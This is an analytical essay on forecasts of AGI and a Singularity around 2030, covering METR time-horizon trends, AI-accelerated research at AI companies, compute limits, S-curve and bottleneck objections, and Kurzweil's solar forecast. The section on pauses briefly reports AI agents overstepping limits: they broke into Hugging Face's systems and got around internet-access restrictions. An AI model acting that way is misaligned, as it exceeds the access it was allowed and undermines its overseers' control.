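The table gives the simplest version of the current case for a date around 2030. Even the slowest trend gets there by 2031, so the forecast doesn't depend on the recent acceleration continuing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, builds on the same data. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the group called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

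But a model that finishes half of all year-long software projects is still not AGI, which would have to do nearly all intellectual work. A 50% success rate is also not very reliable. If b stays at 1, a model with a 2,000-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time only on tasks of about 20 hours. This unreliability may not matter when an employer can cheaply run ten attempts and keep the one that works, but it matters a great deal when a failure is expensive or takes months to notice.

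### How solid the trend is

The starting value of 16 hours is also at the edge of what METR could measure. Its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and METR treats anything above 16 hours on that set as unreliable. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. By early March METR had already put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast seemed much too low. However, the 95% confidence interval for the Opus 4.6 estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a person would need.

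A wrong starting value moves the date less than a wrong doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error of that size is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates in the table by three and a half to eight months. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, and METR had not published the data needed to test this.

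*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) identifies another problem, based on data from 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A trend that includes the earlier, easier gains may overestimate how fast time horizons will grow from here.

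The choice of tasks is harder to correct for. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports faster progress on three measures, but they mostly cover programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model makes many attempts and is adjusted to repeat what worked. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

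In November 2026, METR added tests relevant to AI research, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks are much longer and more open-ended, and some abilities measured on them are still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results weaken the case that AI will soon take over AI research, because researchers spend much of their time deciding which questions are worth asking and whether an answer is any good.

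### From test tasks to work inside AI companies

Naam thinks the test results badly overstate how well AI does real work. From data released by Google and OpenAI, he calculates that their AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upwards to allow for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

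A gap of that size is only about five doublings, so at four months each it would delay the forecast by less than two years. Naam knows this. His more serious claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's agents at 23% in March and 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and at 13% and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Drawing METR's S-shaped curve through the two points for each month gives a rough 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16, so the agents became much better at hard tasks but not much more dependable on short ones.

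If both trends continued, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030, and the 80% horizon would reach it in the mid-2040s. Two data points a month are weak evidence for either date, and tasks of 13 minutes are far shorter than those in the two groups used here. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI also cautions that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. Still, the same data can support a forecast of 2030 or one more than a decade later, depending on whether the required success rate is 50% or 80%.

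### AI systems that speed up AI research

These extrapolations use a fixed doubling time, but in an intelligence explosion it would shrink. An early sign would be a company whose models improve faster as AI takes over more of its research.

AI companies report that AI is taking over much of their research. Anthropic says that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models to rate this. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, extended this trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.) The extrapolation assumes that the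 last tasks are no harder to automate than the first, but METR's results on judgement suggest that they may be harder.

OpenAI has a slightly later target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By November, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. When asked about the key ideas behind the latest models, OpenAI's staff mostly credited people, though some who work on the first stage of training said they had developed certain solutions with an agent.

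None of these figures shows how much faster the models themselves are improving. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That seemed to count against an intelligence explosion in progress, but only narrowly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that a private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

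METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025, the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

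The public can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it "hard to say exactly how much".

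The remaining evidence is less clear than the headline figure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look more impressive. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to growth in spending and other inputs.

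OpenAI's own measurements show a much smaller change. Its internal version of the same index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17% faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has written that its models' ability to predict text improved much faster in 2026. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* notes that OpenAI credits this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only in part to automation. Pachocki still thinks that AI-driven research could produce many basic advances in quick succession "as soon as 2027".

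Staff surveys give much higher estimates than any index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal polls in which Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure is accurate, research might go only twice as fast. For example, if AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole takes about half as long.

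AI is therefore probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but the size of the effect and its share of the overall acceleration are much less certain. The date of a Singularity depends more on whether progress keeps accelerating. If progress stays at twice its old rate, the four years from 2027 to 2030 will bring eight years of progress at the old rate. If the rate is double the old one in 2027 and then doubles again each year, they will bring thirty (2 + 4 + 8 + 16). A single doubling is consistent with both scenarios. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

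### Why growth in computing may end around 2030

Todd's *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025) makes another argument for a date near the end of the decade. AI has improved quickly because companies have rapidly increased the computing power, money and researchers devoted to it. Todd expected that they could keep doing so until sometime between 2028 and 2032, when they would run short of money, electricity, chips and trained people. Progress would then slow unless AI had become capable enough to keep it going.

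Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year and could probably keep doing so until 2030. A run might then use about ten thousand times as much computing power as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI identified electricity supply and the capacity to make advanced chips as the tightest limits on this growth.

Spending can't keep up for long with the growth in computing that training runs need. If they need four times as much computing each year, and $1 buys 40% more of it each year, spending has to multiply by about 2.9 each year. A company that spent $1 billion on a training run in 2026 would have to spend about $67 billion in 2030 and $1.6 trillion in 2033. The 2033 figure is roughly a twentieth of what the United States produces in a year. If investors tolerated twice as much spending, this growth could continue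 for about eight more months.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, applies the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. Time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Companies at first used only a small part of their computing for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that share quickly by moving computing from other uses. Once the share is large, computing for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total computing. The post therefore predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, though it still gives a median estimate of three years until AGI.

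The scaling argument implies that the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is highest before the early 2030s and falls afterwards. It doesn't show that AGI will arrive by 2030, because AI research could hit the limits and slow down while AGI is still far off. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and finds in 2033 that it hasn't come should conclude that the period of fastest growth in computing has probably passed, and consider much later dates instead of just moving the forecast back three years. Better algorithms could soften the slowdown by getting more out of the same chips.

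### Forecasts of AGI and forecasts of a Singularity

Published forecasts range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they concern different events. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives one of the earliest dates. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him in November 2026: "Unfortunately, it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all." He says "after all" because he had moved to later dates since his group's *AI 2027* scenario. He is predicting the feedback loop, which is much closer to the Singularity than AGI is.

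Metaculus, a website where thousands of people make forecasts, has two relevant questions. The easier one requires a single system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and learn an old video game. In late July 2026, its forecasters expected such a system in August 2028. The harder one requires a system that can pass a longer Turing test that includes images and sound, give expert-level answers in many subjects, program well and assemble a complicated model car. They expected this second system in October 2032. A system that met the harder requirements would come close to AGI that can also do physical tasks, but neither question requires the system to improve itself or change the world.

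The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies the accuracy of forecasts, uses a stricter definition of AGI: a system that outperforms professionals who are better than 90% of their colleagues, in every mainly non-physical occupation. In its survey in April and May 2026, the median expert expected this in 2050, and the median "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record on earlier questions, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median estimate of the chance of that was 80%. Together, these answers suggest a roughly 40% chance of such a system by 2050. FRI suspects that its experts are too cautious, because AI has recently done much better on tests than the median expert predicted.

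The research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that could do every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap shows how strongly the answers depended on wording. The survey also predates all of the time-horizon evidence.

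| Forecaster | Event | Date | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | Close to a Singularity |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated AI researcher (a target) | March 2028 | A step towards an intelligence explosion |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | Less than AGI |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI, with some physical ability | October 2032 | Roughly AGI |
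| FRI experts, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 | A strict form of AGI |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | AGI including physical tasks |

Of these forecasts, only Kokotajlo's is for anything like a Singularity by 2030. Metaculus forecasters think AGI is likely in the early 2030s, and the two surveys put it around the middle of the century. None of the three covers when technological change would become radically faster, so citing them for a Singularity, like citing Kurzweil's 2029, requires assuming that one would soon follow AGI.

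Agreement among people who expect something dramatic within a few years is also weaker evidence than it seems. Mother Jones describes them as a small world in which many people know one another, and notes that the premises of their forecasts are still hotly contested. Many of them also draw on the same METR data. Several moved their dates forward together when METR's November report came out, although its most important parts were missing and they had little other new evidence.

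### Pauses and a slower pace

Projecting all of these trends forward assumes that the companies will keep going as fast as they can. In 2026, however, OpenAI paused or delayed work several times. After its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until the end of August. In September it paused other training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, and it cancelled the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model.

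Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

The effect on the dates seems small so far. METR measured the doubled pace at Anthropic in October, after Amodei's appeal. thezvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A pause of a few weeks delays a trend by a few weeks if researchers then resume their old rate.

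A lasting limit on the pace of progress would matter more. Pachocki has proposed that the leading companies agree not to exceed certain levels of capability until they can better understand and monitor their models. Under the four-month trend, the time horizon reaches a working year in mid-2028. If such an agreement halved the rate of progress from November 2026, the time horizon would reach a working year in early 2030 instead.

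## Why a growth curve may not continue

A trend can also end without a deliberate slowdown. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling, and he generalized the pattern into a law of acceleration. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that he later extended the law to human thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He couldn't tell from past doublings how many were still to come, and critics make the same objection to the curves for computing and AI.

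### Saturation

Every real exponential has to stop sometime, as *Technological forecasting*, a page on the AI Alignment Forum, points out. The trouble is that a logistic curve gives very little warning of its ceiling. Compare it with its matching exponential, the curve it would have followed if there were no ceiling. With time t counted from the logistic's midpoint, the two are:

logistic: x = K ÷ (1 + e^(−kt))

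exponential: K·e^(kt)

Dividing the logistic by the exponential gives 1 ÷ (1 + e^(kt)), which equals 1 − x/K, so the logistic is below the exponential by the fraction x/K. The gap is 1% when the logistic has reached a hundredth of its ceiling, K, and 10% when it has reached a tenth.

Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling. At a tenth of the ceiling, the logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential it first resembled, and few measures of technology are accurate enough to reveal that gap. METR's margin of error for a single AI model's time horizon can exceed a factor of two. After a little over three more doublings, the exponential reaches the ceiling, while the logistic curve is only halfway there. If AI time horizons had a ceiling and were now at a tenth of it, an exponential forecast with a four-month doubling time would be too high by a factor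 of two in about a year, with almost no sign of the slowdown in today's data.

Modis, who drew the milestone curves, argues in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012) that all exponentials eventually level off into S-curves, because natural growth depends both on how much has already grown and on how much room is left. For example, the running total of American oil production fitted an exponential well from 1859 to 1951, when it had reached about 20% of the ceiling he calculates. He also argues that a growth process starts to have serious effects on society at roughly a tenth of its ceiling (between 7% and 13% in his examples). From that point it can increase at most fourteenfold, which he considers too little for a Singularity.

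Computing fits this rule badly. Computers were plainly affecting society by 1989, and the largest chips of 2022 had nearly a hundred thousand times as many transistors as a leading 1989 processor. Modis's ceilings are also hard to rely on. In 2012 he wrote that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, but it is now above 90%. His S-curve for world population levels off at around 9 billion people when fitted to the twentieth century, and at 1,750 billion when fitted to the last two thousand years. The early part of an S-curve contains very little information about its ceiling, which makes it hard to predict a slowdown as well as a Singularity.

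Kurzweil, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that any single method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, grows exponentially only until its potential runs out, but he expects a different method to take over then. Fisher and Severini explain that he pictures a cascade of S-curves, each steeper than the one before, which add up to a steady exponential. Computing had already gone from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. According to Modis, Kurzweil also answers that the cascade as a whole will level off one day, but so long after the Singularity that it makes no practical difference.

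Modis replies that the small curves add up to a large S-curve with its own ceiling. In *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011), he also stresses that growth pauses between the small curves, and he estimates that each lull lasts about as long as the burst before it. Kurzweil interprets a faster turnover of technologies as acceleration, but in Modis's model it is a sign that the large curve has passed its midpoint, because product life cycles lengthen until then and shorten afterwards. Under this model, a dock worker who sees the names on computer boxes change three times as often as they used to can infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted.

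The history of computing has fit Kurzweil's view better than Modis's, but Kurzweil chose that example. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a LessWrong post, argues that he leaves out the many technologies that have broken his law. Airliners, for instance, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. For growth to continue, a successor technology has to exist and be ready in time.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) dates an AI milestone to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast the next milestone with his 2012 logistic curve. He expects another around 2050 and less novelty after that. But the 28 years between the Internet and AI are the shortest gap between milestones in his new table, so the slowdown is still entirely a forecast.

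### A cascade fitted to AI

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a cascade to AI. It fits a running count of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 with the sum of three logistic curves, one for each wave of activity in the field's history.

| Wave | Year of fastest growth | Systems added by the end of the wave |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1957 | 15 |
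| Second | 1993 | 63 |
| Third | 2024 | 1,665 |

On this fit, the current wave grew fastest in mid-2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough starts another. A separate curve, fitted to the number of AI papers posted online from 2008 to 2023, has its midpoint in late 2024. Jin and colleagues conclude that a Singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

It is too early to test the main forecast. Its curve puts the number of new systems per year in mid-2026 only about 5% below the peak, and a year's count could easily vary by more than that. By the start of 2030, the number should be about a third below the peak.

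The results for separate fields are easier to check, and one of them looks wrong. The curve for papers on language, the field that includes chatbots, has its midpoint in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It implies about 4,000 new papers in 2022 and only about 1,700 in 2026, which is hard to believe because language models became the AI industry's main product in those years. METR's time horizons have also grown faster since 2024 than before, although they measure ability rather than the number of systems.

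The statistical case for S-curves is also weaker than it seems. Jin and colleagues compared several formulas using a score that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. For the total count, a cascade of three logistic curves scored 169 and a simple exponential scored 444. But a formula developed for stock-market bubbles, which usually describes growth that speeds up towards a critical date, also scored 169. Both fit the record, so we can't tell from it which of them future growth will follow.

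The forecast of a fading wave also assumes that no fourth wave arrives in time, yet Jin and colleagues expect new breakthroughs before the third wave runs out. The third wave's ceiling is 26 times the second's, and a fourth wave on that scale would closely resemble Kurzweil's cascade. For questions about 2030, the timing of the waves is more useful. The first three peaked more than thirty years apart, so if the present methods run out, the wait for new ones could be long.

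### What the curves measure

Counts of AI systems, patents or computing power do not measure intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) adds that the shape of a growth curve depends on the scale. If a machine scores 10, 100 and 1,000 in successive years, its score is growing exponentially. On a logarithmic scale, the same results are 1, 2 and 3, which form a straight line. Walsh calls this a quibble, but it applies to current AI. METR's time horizons grow exponentially, while Epoch AI's index of the leading models has risen by a fairly steady 14 points a year.

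Computer hardware can improve much faster than the things people care about. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) notes in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Output per person in the United States, a rough guide to living standards, somewhat more than doubled over the same fifty years.

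Thorstad also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. He infers that intelligence could grow exponentially only if hardware grew faster than exponentially. But the choice of scale also affects his evidence. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. A program whose rating rises linearly is therefore improving its odds exponentially.

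No scale is the correct one, so it makes more sense to ask what a machine at a given level can do. Walsh's objection doesn't depend on measurement. He argues that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Neural networks learned to recognise speech very well, but people still had to improve the learning algorithms. That was a fair description in 2016, but AI agents now do part of AI research. METR's tests suggest that they are weakest at judging which work is worth doing, so Walsh's distinction still matters.

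He also doubts that human intelligence marks a special point beyond which growth runs away. A commenter on Riley Harris's Effective Altruism Forum summary of Thorstad's paper suggests that it might, because humans are probably close to the least intelligent creatures that could design something smarter than themselves. The commenter reasons that our talent for science is a by-product of skills such as using tools and dealing with one another. If so, machines could become much more intelligent than humans, but this wouldn't show how quickly they could do it.

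In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth would follow.

### Research that gets harder

Even if a machine can improve itself, the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first adds 50% to its original ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The machine could then improve forever without doubling its ability. Walsh uses this kind of series to show that endless self-improvement need not produce a large total gain.

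There is good evidence that research gets harder. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared progress in several fields with the effort put into them. As Thorstad reports, they found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling on schedule only because the industry increased its research effort about eighteen-fold, doubling it roughly every ten years. Thorstad gives two other examples. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but crop yields were growing 15% more slowly.

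As Harris explains, a simple argument for an intelligence explosion starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that computers doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. If that were so, more intelligent designers would make the doublings come faster. But if the effort had to grow all along, the argument is weaker, because some of the extra intelligence would only make up for the harder problems.

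Proponents reply that AI can supply the research effort, and the semiconductor figures support them more than Thorstad suggests. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of capacity needed about 14% more effort than the last. If AI systems did the research, and twice the computing power meant twice as many of them, each doubling would supply 100% more effort. In Jones's equation, β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) would be about a fifth of λ (how much extra researchers help), well within the range where growth keeps accelerating.

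But making chips takes more than research effort. A new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars, and the AI researchers would have to wait for someone to build it. Transistors are also approaching the size of atoms, so the next 21 doublings may be much harder than the last 21. Semiconductors are an unusually favourable case. In crop research, progress slowed even though research effort increased.

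Thorstad answers that the difficulty is in the problem, so it will slow down an artificial researcher too. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement does become large over many rounds, but the number of AI researchers would multiply over the same rounds. Which effect is larger depends on how λ compares with β.

Thorstad also thinks proponents need to show more than the possibility of an intelligence explosion. Such an extraordinary claim needs very strong evidence, and he finds theirs thin. For example, the philosopher David Chalmers argued that a small advantage in design ability produces a large advantage in the thing designed, since Alan Turing helped invent the computer and an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single comparison, from a time when the easy discoveries in computing had yet to be made. A commenter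 on Harris's summary reasonably asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, could convince Thorstad, though the question doesn't strengthen Chalmers's example.

### The slowest step

Research and production both consist of many steps, and speeding up most of them may achieve little if the rest stay slow. Thorstad takes this argument from *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. If AI can speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the last tenth, the whole can never go more than ten times as fast. The general formula is:

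overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/a)

Here, s is the share of the original working time that AI can speed up, and a is how many times faster AI makes that work.

| Share AI can speed up | Overall speed-up if a = 10 | Overall speed-up if a = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

Once AI is very fast, the overall speed of work depends almost entirely on the part AI can't do. Moving from 90% to 99% automation then increases overall speed far more than making the automated part even faster. The same limit applies to an economy whose products complement one another to a particular degree. If half of its work became a thousand times as productive and the other half didn't change, total output would only about double.

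Tom Davidson's 2021 report and a 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the case for explosive growth, meaning roughly 30% a year, or about ten times the rate in today's rich countries. In this argument, as in the feedback loop that Alexander thinks AI might restore, companies could buy AI workers as well as machines, so a shortage of people would no longer make each extra machine less useful.

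Suppose machines and AI workers worth $100 produce $60 of output a year after running costs, and their owners reinvest half of it. The stock of machines and AI workers then grows by 30% a year without any new inventions. Any invention that raises the $60 also raises the growth rate, so growth can become hyperbolic even though ideas keep getting harder to find. A commenter on Harris's summary makes this argument against Thorstad. The model assumes that AI can do most economically useful tasks and that an economy can turn its output into more AI workers.

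Thorstad answered that his paper is about an intelligence explosion, which is separate from faster economic growth. He also distinguishes accelerated growth, a jump to a higher steady rate, from accelerating growth, in which the rate keeps rising. By his definition, steady growth of 10% a year would not be a Singularity, even if it lasted forever. The distinction is sound, but it is little help to someone making forecasts for 2100, because even steady growth of 30% a year would make an economy nearly fourteen times as large in ten years.

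The more important disagreement is over whether AI could do nearly everything. Another commenter argues that more of one input can often make up for a shortage of another. A company that runs short of training data can use computing power to produce more, or look for algorithms that need less. This is plausible for work done entirely on a computer. A third commenter points out that bottlenecks did not stop AI from becoming superhuman at chess, but a chess program needs nothing from outside except electricity. A power station needs land, steel, permits and a grid connection, and people would have to cut emissions or build sea walls in the same physical economy.

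Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss reasons for doubt. Regulation could slow AI down, companies might hold back systems they can't control, and earlier inventions as important as electricity and the computer arguably brought no large jump in the growth rate. That history is the best evidence for bottlenecks, though neither invention could take over most of the work people do. The bottleneck argument therefore implies a limit on growth, which could be anywhere from a doubling to a thousandfold increase, depending on how much work is left for people.

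### Physical limits

Transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and Thorstad notes that engineers can push only so much power through a circuit before it overheats. Some problems are too large for any realistic computer. A program that must check every possible combination of a set of items needs twice the computing power for each item added, so a thousandfold increase lets it handle only ten more. Walsh raises this general objection but admits that shortcuts often work well in practice. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is near the upper limit, but little reason to assume the limit is far above it.

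The Earth's energy budget sets a firmer limit on growth. People use about 20 trillion watts, and sunlight reaches the Earth at about 174,000 trillion watts, some 8,700 times as much. If energy use grew by 30% a year from 2030, it would match all of that sunlight in about 35 years. At 3% a year, it would take about 300 years.

The limit is real, but an economy would reach it only after the kind of transformation the limit is supposed to prevent. Energy use would already be nearly fourteen times its present level after the first ten years. Bess gives the example of a nuclear chain reaction, which always stops because it uses up its fuel or blows it apart, but by then the bomb has exploded.

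Heat would cause trouble sooner. If energy use grew 30% a year, after about 16 years it would reach about 1% of the rate at which the Earth absorbs sunlight. If that energy came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air so far. Greater efficiency could delay this.

### Objections to the event and objections to the date

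Three of these objections, if correct, would rule out a Singularity at any date. The feedback loop would fade if ideas in AI got harder to find faster than better AI added research effort. It would stall if a large share of the work still needed people, or if machine intelligence could not rise much above the human level. Nobody has established any of the three, and the semiconductor figures are evidence against the first.

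Several other objections concern only the timing. A lull between two S-curves, a shortage of electricity or the years it takes to build a chip factory could easily make 2030 too early and still leave 2050 or 2070 possible. The Earth's energy budget rules out only endless growth. The objections about measurement remove a reason for trusting a date read off a curve, but they don't show that the date is wrong or that the event is impossible.

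An objection only to the date of the Singularity still matters for long-range forecasts, because a delay from 2030 to 2070 would give a slow trend forty more years to cause damage.

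## How dated forecasts of technology and of sea level have turned out

Anyone who dismisses a sea-level projection because they expect a Singularity in 2030 is trusting one long-range forecast over another. People have published both kinds of forecast for decades, and many of the dates they gave have passed.

### Kurzweil's solar forecast

Kurzweil's remarks on climate depended on a forecast about solar power that can now be checked. In his 2007 answer to Edge, he wrote that solar power met one thousandth of the world's energy needs and that this share was doubling every two years. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, so he concluded that solar would replace fossil fuels in 20 years. At that rate, solar's share would have doubled nine times by 2025, reaching 51%.

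Kurzweil later repeated the forecast with new starting figures. In 2011 he told Feeney that solar's share had reached half a percent and needed only eight more doublings, which would take 16 years, plus four more years because demand would grow. Morris (2016), in *Ray Kurzweil: Here's Why Solar Will Dominate Energy Within 12 Years*, reported a talk in which Kurzweil started from 2%. Morris pointed out that six doublings would take 2% to 128%, more than the whole market. This version of the forecast implied a share of about 45% in 2025.

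Solar generated 2,778 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026). Argus Media's *Solar surge halts fossil generation rise* (2026) gives world electricity use that year as 31,779 TWh, so solar supplied about 8.7% of it. Solar's share of all energy was much smaller, because most cars, boilers and furnaces burn fuel directly. Its output was equal to about 10 exajoules, while the world's total energy supply was just over 600 exajoules, according to figures from the Energy Institute, an industry body, reported by Evans and Nam (2026) in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*.

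| | Solar's share in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Kurzweil's 2007 forecast, all energy | 51% |
| Kurzweil's 2016 forecast, all energy | 45% |
| Measured, electricity only | 8.7% |
| Measured, all energy | 1.7% |

A small part of the gap comes from how the Energy Institute counts energy. It counts all the energy in coal, oil and gas, including the roughly two-thirds that engines and power stations lose as heat, but only the electricity that solar panels produce. If it instead counted the fuel a typical power station would have burned to make the same electricity, solar's share would be about 4%.

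Most of the 2016 error was in the starting figure. Solar generated 256 TWh in 2015, less than 0.2% of the world's energy, so the 2% in Kurzweil's talk was about ten times too high and closer to solar's share of electricity. The growth rate was also too high, but by less. Doubling every two years would have multiplied solar generation by 32 between 2015 and 2025, but it grew about elevenfold.

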